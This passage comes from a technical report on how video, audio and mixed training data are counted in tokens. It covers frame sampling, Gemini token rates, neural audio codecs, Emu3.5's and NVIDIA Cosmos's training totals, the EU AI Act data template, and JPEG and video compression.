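Going from 1 to 5 frames per second helped the Gemini models a lot and the Qwen models much less. Going from 5 to 16 would roughly triple the token count with almost no gain. For models that receive frames as separate images, Liu and colleagues capped the input at 64 frames at the lowest rate and 128 at the others, so on longer clips the higher rates added fewer frames than the stated rates would imply. People got 84% right on a sample of the questions.

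Missing frames explain only part of the gap between models and people. For 300 of the questions, reviewers looked at the frames that open models had received at 8 frames per second. They judged the frames sufficient to answer at least 278, yet the models answered only 21% to 32% of those correctly.

More frames can make the answers worse. In *TimeBlind* (2026), another test of understanding events over time, all models did best at 5 frames per second and worse at 10. *LazySloth* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model fell from 47.0% to 11.5% on one set of short clips when it received every frame instead of one per second, while a Gemma model barely changed.

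The benefit of more frames also depends on the question. In *DataVista* (2026), a test on videos that present data, raising the number of frames from 8 to 32 improved basic chart reading by 11.6 points, but the two harder levels, which involve temporal reasoning and narrative, by only 4.7 and 2.1 points. *Dense Video Understanding with Gated Residual Tokenization* (2025) argues that existing benchmarks rarely require high frame rates, so a score that doesn't rise with more frames may mean only that the questions were about things that stay on screen.

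These tests all use finished models, so they don't estimate how much a model could learn by training on the discarded frames. *CoPE-VideoLM* (2026) trained a model at 1 frame per second and found that its performance improved when tested at 2 but dropped at 3. According to the paper, the drop is probably due to the mismatch between training and testing, which more varied training might fix.

### Token rates per second at Google

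For Gemini 3 and 4, Google's guide to media resolution lists 70 tokens per video frame by default and 280 at the high setting, plus 25 tokens per second of audio. At one frame per second, video with sound uses 95 tokens per second by default and 305 at the high setting. By default, a photograph sent on its own uses 16 times as many tokens as the same picture sent as a frame of video.

Google's other pages give different figures. Its video guide gives 66 or 258 tokens per frame, or about 100 or 300 per second including sound, timestamps and other metadata. Its page on counting tokens gives a fixed rate of 263 per second, but further down repeats the figures of 100 and 300. The GDELT Project's *Gemini 3 Flash*, a comparison of settings by a group that analyses world news, supports the figures of 100 and 300. It found that a 30-minute broadcast took 191,478 tokens at low resolution and 559,560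 at high, or 106 and 311 per second.

The default has also changed. In 2025, a second of video came to about 300 tokens, according to *How does Gemini process videos?*, a blog post that quotes the documentation of the time. The default count has since fallen by about two-thirds, although the sampling rate is still one frame per second.

Several recent Gemini models also have an "agentic" mode, in which the model searches the video and loads only the parts it needs to answer a question, so the token count depends on the question as well as the video. Google's example is an hour-long lecture that takes about 1.08 million tokens in the ordinary mode and might take 108,000 in the agentic one. The larger figure assumes 300 tokens per second. At the default rate of 100, the lecture would take 360,000 tokens, and the saving would be 70% instead of 90%. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, points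 out that Google's advertised token saving of up to 88% and accuracy gain of about 7% come from different benchmarks.

### Fewer tokens for still scenes

Adaptive tokenizers vary the number of tokens with the content, so an hour of video of a parked car takes fewer tokens than an hour of a football match.

*InfoTok* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of giving common items shorter codes to whole videos. Suppose there are only four possible videos, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A fixed-length code needs 2 bits for each video. Codes of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits can also identify every video, and they average 1.75 bits.

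Nobody can calculate the probability of a real video, so InfoTok uses a substitute. It first runs an ordinary tokenizer, one of NVIDIA's Cosmos models, and measures the error $e(x)$ in the rebuilt video $x$. It then sets the number of tokens to

$$N_x = \beta \times \frac{e(x)}{\bar{e}}$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average error over many videos and $\beta$ is the average number of tokens the user is willing to spend. A second network moves the information into the positions that were hardest to reconstruct, and InfoTok drops the rest. In one illustration, a video of a calm dog kept a compression score of 0.40 and one of fighting cats 0.62, where higher means more tokens. On a standard set of test videos, InfoTok matched the quality of the fixed Cosmos tokenizer with about 20% fewer tokens.

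Simpler rules also work. Dave and Patkuri (2026), in *Adaptive Tokenisation Via Temporal Redundancy Masking And Latent Inpainting*, compare each position with the same position one step earlier and drop the later one if the difference is below a threshold. *MTC-VAE* (2026) varies the compression over time, with more frames per step for simple footage. *CoPE-VideoLM* uses the fact that video files already store most frames as changes from earlier ones. It uses 196 tokens for a full frame and 8 for each second of changes, so a full frame followed by nine seconds of changes takes 268 tokens, compared with 1,960 for ten full frames.

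Adaptive counts are better than fixed ones for judging which of two videos has more going on, but they still have no natural scale, because someone has to choose $\beta$ or the threshold. The tokenizer in *Keep-or-Drop?* (2026) used the fewest tokens on time-lapse videos of the sky, as it should. But changing the penalty for using tokens moved its average from 401.5 tokens per clip to 6.9, with badly degraded pictures at the low end.

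### One hour of video

Take an hour of video and sample one frame per second, as Tong and colleagues did. With 14-pixel patches, a frame 224 pixels square gives 16 × 16 = 256 tokens, so the hour comes to

$$3{,}600 \times 1 \times 256 = 921{,}600$$

tokens. Now keep all 24 frames per second at 256 by 256 pixels and use the Cosmos tokenizer on which Ye and colleagues built InfoTok. It merges four frames into one step and gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens per compressed frame:

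$$\frac{3{,}600 \times 24 \times 1{,}024}{4} = 22{,}118{,}400$$

The second count is exactly 24 times the first. Other schemes spread the results further:

| Scheme | Calculation | Tokens for one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 32 frames in all | count reported by Zhao and colleagues | about 3,000 |
| Qwen3-VL, long-video limit | fixed cap | at most 224,000 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, default, with sound | 3,600 × (70 + 25) | 342,000 |
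| LTX-2's compression, 24 frames/s | 3,600 × 24 × 64 ÷ 8 | 691,200 |
| One frame/s, 256 tokens per frame | 3,600 × 256 | 921,600 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, high resolution, with sound | 3,600 × (280 + 25) | 1,098,000 |
| Cosmos, 4 frames per step, 24 frames/s | 3,600 × 24 × 1,024 ÷ 4 | 22,118,400 |

LTX-2's tokenizer processes every frame and still produces fewer tokens than sampling one frame per second, so a low token count doesn't necessarily mean that the software skipped frames.

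Readers therefore can't interpret a figure for "tokens per hour of video", or the size of a training set in video tokens, unless the source names the scheme, including the resolution. In one experiment, Tong and colleagues trained on 520 billion tokens of video and the same amount of text. Counting any repeats, that is about 564,000 hours of video at 921,600 tokens per hour, or about 23,500 hours at 22 million tokens per hour.

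## Audio: neural codecs, token rates and transcripts

A digital recording is a series of measurements called samples. Speech models often work with 24,000 samples per second, so at one token per sample, a minute of speech would be 1.44 million tokens. To shorten the sequence, developers tokenize sound with a neural codec, a trained network that compresses sound into a short stream of codes and can rebuild the sound from them.

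### How a neural codec works

*SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021) introduced a design that many later codecs have adapted. An encoder network shortens the list of samples in four steps, by factors of 2, 4, 5 and 8, so it produces one vector for every 320 samples, or 75 per second. Each of these time steps is called a frame. A quantizer replaces each vector with codes from fixed lists, and a decoder network turns the codes back into a waveform. Engineers train the three parts together, with much the same goals as for image tokenizers.

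The quantizer is the difficult part. At 6,000 bits per second and 75 frames per second, a codec has 80 bits for each frame. A single codebook would need $2^{80}$ codes, about a trillion trillion, which is more than any computer could store.

SoundStream gets around this with residual vector quantization. The quantizer finds the code nearest to the vector in a first codebook, subtracts it, and looks up what is left over (the residual) in a second codebook. It then subtracts that code too, and so on through $Q$ codebooks. Starting from $r_0 = z$, the encoder's vector, each step is

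$$i_k = \underset{j}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \lVert r_{k-1} - c_{k,j} \rVert, \qquad r_k = r_{k-1} - c_{k,i_k}$$

where $c_{k,j}$ is code $j$ in codebook $k$. The tokens are the indices $i_1, \dots, i_Q$, and the decoder receives the sum of the chosen codes.

The same method works with ordinary numbers. Suppose the first list holds 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, and the second holds the whole numbers from −5 to 4. To encode 37, the quantizer picks 40 from the first list and −3 from the second. Together, the lists have only 20 entries but can represent 100 different values. SoundStream's eight 1,024-code codebooks have 8,192 codes in total and can form $2^{80}$ combinations.

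The first code gives a rough version of the frame and each later one refines it, so a codec can drop the last few codes and still produce recognizable sound. Zeghidour and colleagues trained SoundStream with a random number of codebooks for each example, so one model can run at anything from 3,000 to 18,000 bits per second. In listening tests, SoundStream at 3,000 bits per second did better than Opus, a conventional audio format, at 12,000.

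### Token rate and bitrate

If a codec produces $f$ frames per second and describes each with $Q$ codes from codebooks of size $V$, then

$$\text{tokens per second} = f \times Q$$

$$\text{bits per second} = f \times Q \times \log_2 V$$

When the codebooks differ in size, the sum of their $\log_2 V$ values replaces $Q \times \log_2 V$ in the second formula. At 6,000 bits per second, SoundStream has $f$ = 75, $Q$ = 8 and $V$ = 1,024, which gives 600 tokens per second at 10 bits each. Across its full range of bitrates, it uses 4 to 24 codebooks, or 300 to 1,800 tokens per second.

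*High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) describes EnCodec, a codec developed at Meta. For audio sampled 24,000 times per second, EnCodec has the same frame rate and codebook size but allows up to 32 codebooks. Its settings range from 1,500 to 24,000 bits per second, or 150 to 2,400 tokens per second, so the same recording can have 16 times as many tokens at the highest setting as at the lowest.

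As with images, these bitrates are upper limits. The EnCodec team trained a small language model to predict the next codes and used its predictions to compress the stream by up to another 40%. Many speech codecs still allot a preset number of bits to every code, however predictable it is, as Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Neural Speech Compression from a Rate-Distortion Perspective*. They built this kind of prediction into a codec's training. On average, their codec needed 40% fewer bits than existing codecs for the same score on one automatic measure of sound quality, and 76% fewer on another.

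### Codecs in current speech models

Language models need shorter sequences than EnCodec produces. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes a spoken dialogue model from the French laboratory Kyutai and its codec, Mimi. Mimi produces 12.5 frames per second and encodes each frame as 8 tokens. Each token is drawn from a codebook of 2,048 entries, so it takes 11 bits. One second of audio therefore takes 12.5 × 8 = 100 tokens, or 12.5 × 8 × 11 = 1,100 bits.

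Moshi's main network, however, uses only 12.5 positions per second, because it adds the embeddings of a frame's eight codes into one vector. A smaller network predicts the individual codes. Five minutes of speech takes 3,750 positions this way, compared with 30,000 if the codes were laid end to end. The token rate of the same codec can therefore be given as either 100 or 12.5 per second.

The gap between codec tokens and model positions is wider in newer systems. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a codec with 25 frames per second and 20 codes per frame, or 500 tokens per second. A small network then merges every four frames into one vector, so the main model has only 6.25 positions per second, 80 times fewer. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes a speech generator from the French company Mistral whose codec uses 37 codes per frame. One code has 8,192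 possible values and the other 36 have 21 each. The generator adds the codes of each frame together, so its 462.5 tokens per second take up 12.5 positions.

Other developers use a single codebook. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, chose one for a family of open Swiss models because one code per frame gives a flat sequence, like text, and needs no change to the training software. Several codebooks would produce parallel streams that have to be interleaved. The codec they use, WavTokenizer, emits one of 4,096 codes for every 600 audio samples, or 40 tokens per second. In these models, a 512 × 512 pixel image takes 1,024 tokens, about as many as 26 seconds of audio.

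The table compares these codecs with two others. *MOSS-Audio-Tokenizer* (2026) gives the figures for BigCodec, and the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) gives those for Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS. The bitrate for Xiaomi's codec assumes the codebook sizes in *MiMo-Audio* (2025), whose training recipe the newer version follows.

| Codec | Frames per second | Codes per frame | Tokens per second | Bits per second | Positions per second in main model |
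|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, highest setting | 75 | 32 | 2,400 | 24,000 | – |
| SoundStream, 6,000-bit setting | 75 | 8 | 600 | 6,000 | – |
| MiMo-V2.6 | 25 | 20 | 500 | 3,650 | 6.25 |
| Voxtral | 12.5 | 37 | 462.5 | 2,140 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 12.5 | 16 | 200 | – | – |
| Mimi | 12.5 | 8 | 100 | 1,100 | 12.5 |
| BigCodec | 80 | 1 | 80 | 1,040 | – |
| WavTokenizer in Apertus 1.5 | 40 | 1 | 40 | 480 | 40 |

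BigCodec and Mimi have nearly the same bitrate and similar token rates, but Mimi's frames are more than six times as long. Frame rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a codec stores. The speech codec in *ZipCodec* (Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli, 2026) has only 6.25 frames per second but uses 128 bits for each, or 800 bits per second.

Engineers can also use fewer tokens by enlarging the codebook. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) tested this by measuring how well software could recognize speech from the tokens. An older tokenizer with 25 tokens per second and 6,561 codes had an error rate of 13.1% on one English test. Halving the token rate with the same number of codes raised the error rate to 15.4%, and then enlarging the codebook to 59,049 codes lowered it to 12.5%. This last version uses half as many tokens as the older one and, by the formula, over a third fewer bits.

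Speech degrades if a codec's frame rate falls too far. *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) compares versions of one codec trained at different frame rates. The word error rate in the rebuilt speech was 5.4% at 50 frames per second and 7.2% at 12.5, but 29% at 3.125 and 63% at 1.6. The speaker's voice degraded earlier than the words. Between 50 and 12.5 frames per second, a score for similarity to the original speaker fell from 0.93 to 0.82, while a rating of how natural the speech sounded stayed at about 4.0.

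Adaptive codecs vary their frame rate with the sound. FlexiCodec, which *FlexiSLM* (2026) uses for its speech output, starts with 12.5 frames per second and merges neighbouring frames whose features meet a similarity threshold. It averages between 3 and 12.5 frames per second, depending on the threshold.

### Acoustic tokens, semantic tokens and continuous outputs

Acoustic tokens are codec tokens that describe the sound in enough detail to rebuild it. Semantic tokens mostly record what the speaker said. Developers traditionally made them by sorting the outputs of a network trained on unlabelled speech into a fixed set of codes. Semantic tokens lack the detail to restore the recording well, but a language model trained on them produces more intelligible speech than one trained on acoustic tokens alone.

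Mimi combines semantic and acoustic tokens. During training, its first codebook learns to imitate WavLM, a network of the kind just described, and the other seven store acoustic detail. In an earlier version, those seven had to encode whatever the first codebook missed, and sound quality suffered. The final version runs the semantic codebook in parallel with the other seven and adds their outputs. Mimi produces 12.5 semantic tokens per second, which take up 137.5 bits per second. In Voxtral, each frame has 171 bits and contains one semantic code, which takes up 13 bits, and 36 acoustic codes. The main language model predicts only the semantic code, and a smaller network generates the acoustic ones.

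The name "semantic" is misleading. *Voxtral TTS* notes that tokens learned from networks like WavLM are closer to speech sounds than to meanings, so Mistral trained its own to match the internal states of a speech recognition model. *Probing the phon\* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) also notes that the term does not strictly refer to word meaning. *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?* (2026), which studied the rhythm and melody of speech, found the division between Mimi's semantic and acoustic codebooks less clear-cut than its developers had suggested. Counting the tokens in each codebook therefore can't separate a recording's words from its voice.

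Models that take audio as input but don't generate it can skip the codes and use an encoder's continuous output. WavLM produces 50 vectors per second with 1,024 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, that is 819,200 bits per second, about three times the bit rate of the input recording, so most of that capacity must go unused. The encoder in *MiMo-Audio* produces 25 vectors per second before quantization, which matches one of the two rates Google has published for Gemini. Some models have no separate encoder. Xu, Turki and colleagues cite Google's Gemma 4 12B, which feeds raw audio into the language model through a simple projection.

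### Transcripts and the 39-bit estimate

A transcript is much shorter than any of these. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues put English speech at around 3 to 4 text tokens per second. At the usual 0.8 words per token, someone speaking 150 words per minute produces 3.1 tokens per second, and a very fast speaker at 240 words per minute produces 5. Mimi produces 100 tokens per second, about 20 to 30 times as many as a transcript.

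The number of bits in the words is harder to pin down. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 people reading aloud in 17 languages. The texts had much the same meaning in every language. The researchers measured the number of syllables per second, leaving out pauses longer than 150 milliseconds. From separate collections of written text, they estimated the information in a syllable as its entropy given the syllable before it in the same word:

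$$H(S_n \mid S_{n-1}) = -\sum_{s',\,s} p(s', s) \log_2 p(s \mid s')$$

Here $s'$ is the earlier syllable and $s$ the later one. Multiplying the two measurements gives bits per second.

Information per syllable ranged from 4.8 bits in Basque to 8.0 bits in Vietnamese, but speakers of languages with less information per syllable tended to talk faster. Speech averaged 6.6 syllables per second and carried an average of 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of 5 bits per second. The information rate varied less than the speed, but it was far from constant.

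The figure of 39 depends on how much context the calculation allows. *Speech Technology Progress Based on New Machine Learning Paradigm* ignores context and multiplies 10 to 12 speech sounds per second by the 5 or 6 bits needed to tell them apart, which gives roughly 50 to 60 bits per second. Coupé and colleagues use one earlier syllable, and only within a word. A language model uses everything said so far. At the 0.85 bits per byte that Limisiewicz and colleagues reached on English, and 5.5 bytes per word, the words of a 150-word-per-minute speaker carry about 12 bits per second, and those of a 240-word-per-minute speaker about 19. (Conversation may be easier or harder to predict than the text they used.)

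A codec can't get close to these rates by discarding everything except the words. The version with 1.6 frames per second got most of the words wrong, even though it used 192 bits per second, nearly five times the 39-bit estimate. Because it was trained to reproduce sound, it did not learn to reserve its few bits for the words.

A transcript also leaves out useful content, including the speaker's voice, accent and emotion, as well as music and background noise. It usually drops the timing of a conversation too, such as when people interrupt each other or say "OK" while someone else is talking. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues cite an estimate that overlapping speech makes up 10% to 20% of speaking time. *Speech Technology Progress* suggests that adding volume, speed and intonation to the words raises the total to several hundred bits per second, though this is a rough judgment rather than a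 measurement.

Sounds other than speech can't be compared with a transcript. A minute of piano music has no words to transcribe, but Mimi turns it into 6,000 tokens, the same number it produces for a minute of silence. Mistral accounted for this when it trained Voxtral by giving frames without speech less weight in the loss and ignoring very long silences.

### One minute of speech

A one-minute recording of 150 words of English, in one channel with 24,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample, has a transcript of about 825 bytes.

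| Form | Calculation of tokens | Tokens | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed samples | 24,000 × 60, if each sample were a token | 1,440,000 | 23,040,000 |
| EnCodec, 6,000-bit setting | 75 × 8 × 60 | 36,000 | 360,000 |
| Mimi, all eight codebooks | 12.5 × 8 × 60 | 6,000 | 66,000 |
| Mimi, semantic codebook only | 12.5 × 1 × 60 | 750 | 8,250 |
| Transcript | 150 ÷ 0.8 | about 190 | 6,600 as plain text |

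A good language model could compress the transcript of one minute of speech to about 700 bits. The estimate of 39 bits per second would give 2,340 bits, but it assumes the speaker never pauses.

EnCodec produces about 190 times as many tokens as the transcript contains, and Mimi produces 32 times as many. A reported figure of 750 tokens per minute of speech is also ambiguous, because 750 is both the number of semantic tokens and the number of positions in Moshi's main network when it uses all eight codebooks. A reader can't tell from that figure whether the model received the acoustic detail.

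To convert recordings into text-equivalent tokens, a forecaster has to decide how much value to give the content missing from the transcript. Training experiments can help measure that value. Epoch AI lists the efficiency of multimodal tokenizers as one of the uncertainties in its data forecast.

The choice of what to count can decide whether a large audio collection looks like a major source of data. Xiaomi trained the tokenizer for MiMo-V2.6 on 20 million hours of speech, music and other sound. At 500 codes per second, that audio comes to 36 trillion tokens, three-quarters of the 48 trillion Xiaomi used to train the smaller of its two language models. At 6.25 positions per second in the main model, it comes to 450 billion, less than 1% of the 48 trillion.

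## How developers and the EU report mixed training data

Developers usually report a multimodal model's training data as a single total of text, image, video and audio tokens. In early 2026, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on its Kimi website that it had trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion "mixed visual and text tokens". That figure doesn't separate visual tokens from text tokens, and it excludes the text used to train Kimi K2, the model that K2.5 started from. To interpret such a total, a reader needs to know how much of it is text, which tokenizer the developer used, and whether it includes repeated data and captions.

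### Inside Emu3.5's 13.8 trillion tokens

*Emu3.5* (2025) describes a model from the research institute BAAI that processes and generates both text and images, and gives enough detail to break down the training totals. BAAI trained the model on 10.3 trillion tokens in one stage and 3.5 trillion in another. The next table applies the published mix to those totals, assuming that the percentages refer to tokens.

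| Kind of data | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Tokens in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video frames with speech transcripts | 55% | 55% | 7.6 trillion |
| Text only | 20% | 18% | 2.7 trillion |
| Images with captions | 20% | 16% | 2.6 trillion |
| Video clips with captions | 5% | 8% | 0.8 trillion |
| Image editing and similar tasks | – | 3% | 0.1 trillion |

The totals count positions processed during training, not the amount of data BAAI collected. Stage 1 had 700,000 steps, each with 448 sequences of 32,768 tokens, and multiplying the three gives 10.3 trillion. The same calculation gives 3.5 trillion for stage 2. That figure apparently includes blank positions, because the team padded some sequences to full length.

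The token count also includes some data more than once. BAAI had about 500 million captioned images, and stage 1 allowed at most 1,024 tokens per image, so one pass would take at most about 0.5 trillion tokens, plus the captions. Stage 1 used 2.1 trillion tokens of this data, so unless the captions were very long, the model was trained on each image several times. It was trained on the text less than once on average, since the text collection held about 3 trillion tokens.

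The videos totaled about 6.8 million hours. The team kept an average of 0.27 frames per second, or at most 276 visual tokens per second. Continuous speech adds 3 or 4 text tokens per second, so nearly all the tokens in the stage 1 video data are visual. One pass over every video would take at most 6.8 trillion visual tokens, and stage 1 used 5.7 trillion tokens of video with transcripts. BAAI filtered out some of the videos, so the model may have seen the rest more than once.

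The tokenizer produces a quarter as many tokens per image as the one BAAI used for the previous model, Emu3. With the old tokenizer, the same training data would have come to roughly 40 trillion tokens.

During training, BAAI gave errors on visual tokens half the weight of errors on text, to keep the visual tokens from dominating. This was a practical adjustment, and BAAI didn't present it as a measurement of what a visual token is worth. Other developers give image tokens no weight. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes an approach in which the model reads image patches but learns only by predicting the text around them. A count of image tokens therefore doesn't show how many of them, if any, the model was trained to predict.

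### Shares, repeats and captions

Images made up a smaller share of the training data in earlier models, about 37% for Chameleon and 17% for Qwen-VL, an early Alibaba model. These percentages depend on the tokenizer too. If Chameleon's 37% is a share of tokens, at 1,024 per image, the same images would make up 13% of the total at MAGVIT-v2's 256 tokens each and less than 2% at TiTok's 32.

*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares different mixes under a fixed budget of visual and text tokens. Moonshot got better results by adding visual data early at a lower ratio than by following the usual advice, which is to add it late at a high ratio, such as 50% or more. But a developer who halves the number of tokens per image can include twice as many images at the same ratio, so the best ratio for one tokenizer may not suit another.

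A share can also refer to samples. *InternVideo3* (2026) describes a mix of 16 million samples, or 13.5 billion tokens, in which video makes up 15% of the samples and 43% of the tokens. Images with text make up 55% of the samples and 30% of the tokens.

NVIDIA has reported training data for one model family in both tokens and samples. According to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026), the company said it trained Cosmos 3 on 20 trillion tokens, including nearly a billion images, 400 million videos, sound, text and records of human and robot actions. For the part of the model that interprets images and video, *Cosmos 3* (2026) gives the training data as 24.2 million samples. A photograph with a question attached counts as one sample, and so does a dashcam recording of up to five minutes.

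Papers on smaller experiments often report more clearly how many times data was repeated. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) describes a 40-billion-token training run in which half the tokens came from images and their accompanying text. The model saw most of the sources about three times and the document collection Docmatix 6.5 times, so the 20 billion image-text tokens included at most about 7 billion distinct ones. Each image came with an average of 86 text tokens in the standard mix, 176 in a mix with more documents, and 21 in a captions-only mix.

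*Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) leaves text out of its count. The researchers took one frame every five seconds from YouTube videos and grouped the frames into 6.99 million 16-frame clips. They report 64.4 billion visual tokens, which works out to 576 per frame, or about 115 per second of video.

| Model or experiment | Total | Part with images or video | Unit behind a visual token | Repeats counted | Accompanying text counted |
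|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3.5 | 13.8 trillion | about 80% | 16 × 16 pixels | yes | yes |
| Cosmos 3 | 20 trillion | mostly video | 4 frames of 32 × 32 pixels, for generation | – | yes |
| InternVideo3, continued pretraining | 13.5 billion | 73% | – | – | yes |
| *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* | 40 billion | 50% | patches, with no separate encoder | yes | yes |
| *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* | 64.4 billion | 100% | 1/576 of a frame | no | no |

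### NVIDIA's 9,000 trillion tokens

The most extreme total belongs to the first Cosmos models, which NVIDIA released in January 2025. They generate video for developers of robots and self-driving cars. Ming-Yu Liu of NVIDIA, in *NVIDIA Makes Cosmos World Foundation Models Openly Available*, wrote that the company had trained them on 9,000 trillion tokens from 20 million hours of data. Dividing the tokens by the number of seconds gives

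$$\frac{9{,}000 \times 10^{12}}{20 \times 10^{6} \times 3{,}600} = 125{,}000 \text{ tokens per second}$$

(NVIDIA's developer website describes the total as "including" the 20 million hours, so it may cover some other data too.)

NVIDIA's total is about 18 times the median estimate for all the text on the indexed web, which is 510 trillion tokens. But if someone talked nonstop through all 20 million hours, at 150 words per minute, the transcripts would come to only about 0.2 trillion tokens.

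*NVIDIA Cosmos video dataset* reconstructs where the figure of 9,000 trillion tokens probably came from. It assumes video at 30 frames per second and 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with one token for every block of 8 by 8 pixels across eight frames. Each group of eight frames therefore produces 240 × 135 = 32,400 tokens. At 3.75 groups per second, this gives 121,500 tokens per second, which is within 3% of NVIDIA's rate.

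If this is right, NVIDIA converted its entire raw collection into tokens, including footage that it never used for training. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes much of the raw video as redundant or uninformative. NVIDIA cut the video into single shots, filtered out static and poor-quality clips, and removed about 30% of the training data as duplicates. About 100 million clips of 2 to 60 seconds remained for pretraining, which add up to at most 1.7 million hours, or 8% of the original 20 million.

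The models also used fewer tokens per second than the headline implies. For the main high-resolution stage, NVIDIA used frames of 1,280 by 704 pixels and merged each 2-by-2 block of tokens into one. A 121-frame clip, about five seconds long, therefore becomes 80 × 44 × 16 = 56,320 tokens, or roughly 11,000 per second. At that rate, one pass over the 100 million clips would involve between 2 and 67 trillion tokens, depending on their average length.

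NVIDIA also had too little computing power to train the models on 9,000 trillion tokens. It trained them all in three months on 10,000 H100 chips, each of which can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second at 16-bit precision, according to Epoch AI. Even with no idle time, the cluster could perform only about $7.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Training just the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, on 9,000 trillion tokens would take $2.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations under $C = 6ND$, nearly three times as many.

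The same 20 million hours would produce very different totals at the rates of other systems:

| Rate applied | Tokens per second | Tokens for 20 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's announcement | 125,000 | 9,000 trillion |
| First Cosmos, high-resolution training | about 11,000 | 800 trillion |
| Cosmos 3's compression, 1,280 × 704 pixels, 24 frames/s | 5,280 | 380 trillion |
| Emu3.5, stage 1 | at most 276 | 20 trillion |
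| *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* | 115 | 8.3 trillion |
| Gemini 3 and 4, default, with sound | 95 | 6.8 trillion |
| Transcript of nonstop speech | 3.1 | 0.2 trillion |

NVIDIA's stated total fell by a factor of 450, from 9,000 trillion tokens for the first Cosmos to 20 trillion for Cosmos 3. Cosmos 3 had 400 million videos, compared with about 100 million pretraining clips for the first model, so the lower token total doesn't mean it was trained on less video. The average lengths may differ, however.

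### Images and hours in the EU template

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. Developers tick one of three size bands for each kind of data:

| Kind of data | Unit | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
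|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | tokens | under 1 billion | 1 billion to 10 trillion | over 10 trillion |
| Images | images | under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | over 1 billion |
| Audio | hours | under 10,000 | 10,000 to 1 million | over 1 million |
| Video | hours | under 10,000 | 10,000 to 1 million | over 1 million |

Developers may report the size of text in another unit. They report a video's soundtrack as part of the video. They measure the data after processing and before training, so footage they filter out doesn't count, and a dataset used three times should count once. They can describe their tokenizer or sampling rate in an optional comment.

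In a January 2025 presentation of an earlier draft, the European Commission's AI Office (2025) proposed asking developers for the number of text tokens or bytes, the number of images, and the minutes of audio and video. The final template uses broad bands instead, which are less detailed. The Commission explains that it had to balance transparency against trade secrets, and it doesn't require developers to disclose the exact mix of their data.

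Counting images and hours avoids most of the problems with multimodal tokens. Emu3.5's videos would total 6.8 million hours even if BAAI had kept its old tokenizer. The template also shows the effect of filtering. NVIDIA's 20 million hours of raw video would be far into the highest band, but the clips used to pretrain the first Cosmos models would reach it only if they averaged more than 36 seconds.

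Hours don't show how much of a video the model received. An hour of film supplies 720 frames if sampled every five seconds, but 86,400 at its full rate of 24 frames per second. In a count of images, a thumbnail counts as much as a detailed scan of a newspaper page. A reader needs the resolution and sampling rate to work out the sequence length or the training compute.

The bands are also too wide for most comparisons. Gopher's 300 billion text tokens and Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion are both in the middle band, which spans a factor of 10,000. The same band covers different amounts of data in different media. The top band for images starts at 1 billion images, or about 1 trillion tokens at Chameleon's rate, while the top band for text starts at 10 trillion tokens.

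Developers don't have to convert between media to report sizes in the template, but they do to list sources. Large developers must list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content "in a representative manner across modalities". Ranking a video site against a newspaper requires a common unit, which the template doesn't provide. At the rate in NVIDIA's announcement, an hour of video would count as 450 million tokens, as many as about 3,600 books of 100,000 words each.

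## Redundancy: what compression and token removal show

At the rate in NVIDIA's announcement, a minute of video of an empty car park comes to 7.5 million tokens, nearly all of which repeat earlier ones. Researchers can find out how much of a token count is repetition by compressing the data to see how small it gets, or by removing tokens to see how well a model still performs.

### How JPEG and video codecs save space

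JPEG, the usual format for photographs, saves space mainly by dropping detail that people rarely notice. It separates brightness from colour and usually halves the colour resolution in each direction, because human eyes see colour less sharply. That alone halves the number of values. It then cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. Finally, it divides the amount of each pattern, $F_k$, by a preset step size $Q_k$ and rounds the result:

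$$q_k = \operatorname{round}\left(\frac{F_k}{Q_k}\right)$$

Finer patterns generally get larger steps. With a step of 40, an amount of 7 becomes 0 and that detail is lost. With a step of 16, an amount of 530 becomes 33, which the decoder turns back into 528. In a typical block, most of the 64 values become zeros, which take almost no space.

Video codecs such as H.264 store an occasional full frame in much the same way. For each block in the frames between, the codec finds a similar block in a nearby frame and stores only how far it has moved and what else has changed. A block that hasn't changed takes almost no data to store.

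A photograph 1,024 pixels square takes up 3.1 megabytes uncompressed. As a JPEG of ordinary quality, at roughly 2 bits per pixel, it takes up about 260 kilobytes, a twelfth as much. Video compresses much further. Uncompressed high-definition video (1,920 by 1,080 pixels at 24 frames per second) takes 149 megabytes per second, while a typical stream uses around 5 megabits, or 0.6 megabytes, per second, about 240 times less. Saving each frame as a separate JPEG at 2 bits per pixel would take 12 megabytes per second, about 20 times as much as the stream. That difference comes mostly from the similarity between frames, and partly from the stream's coarser rounding.

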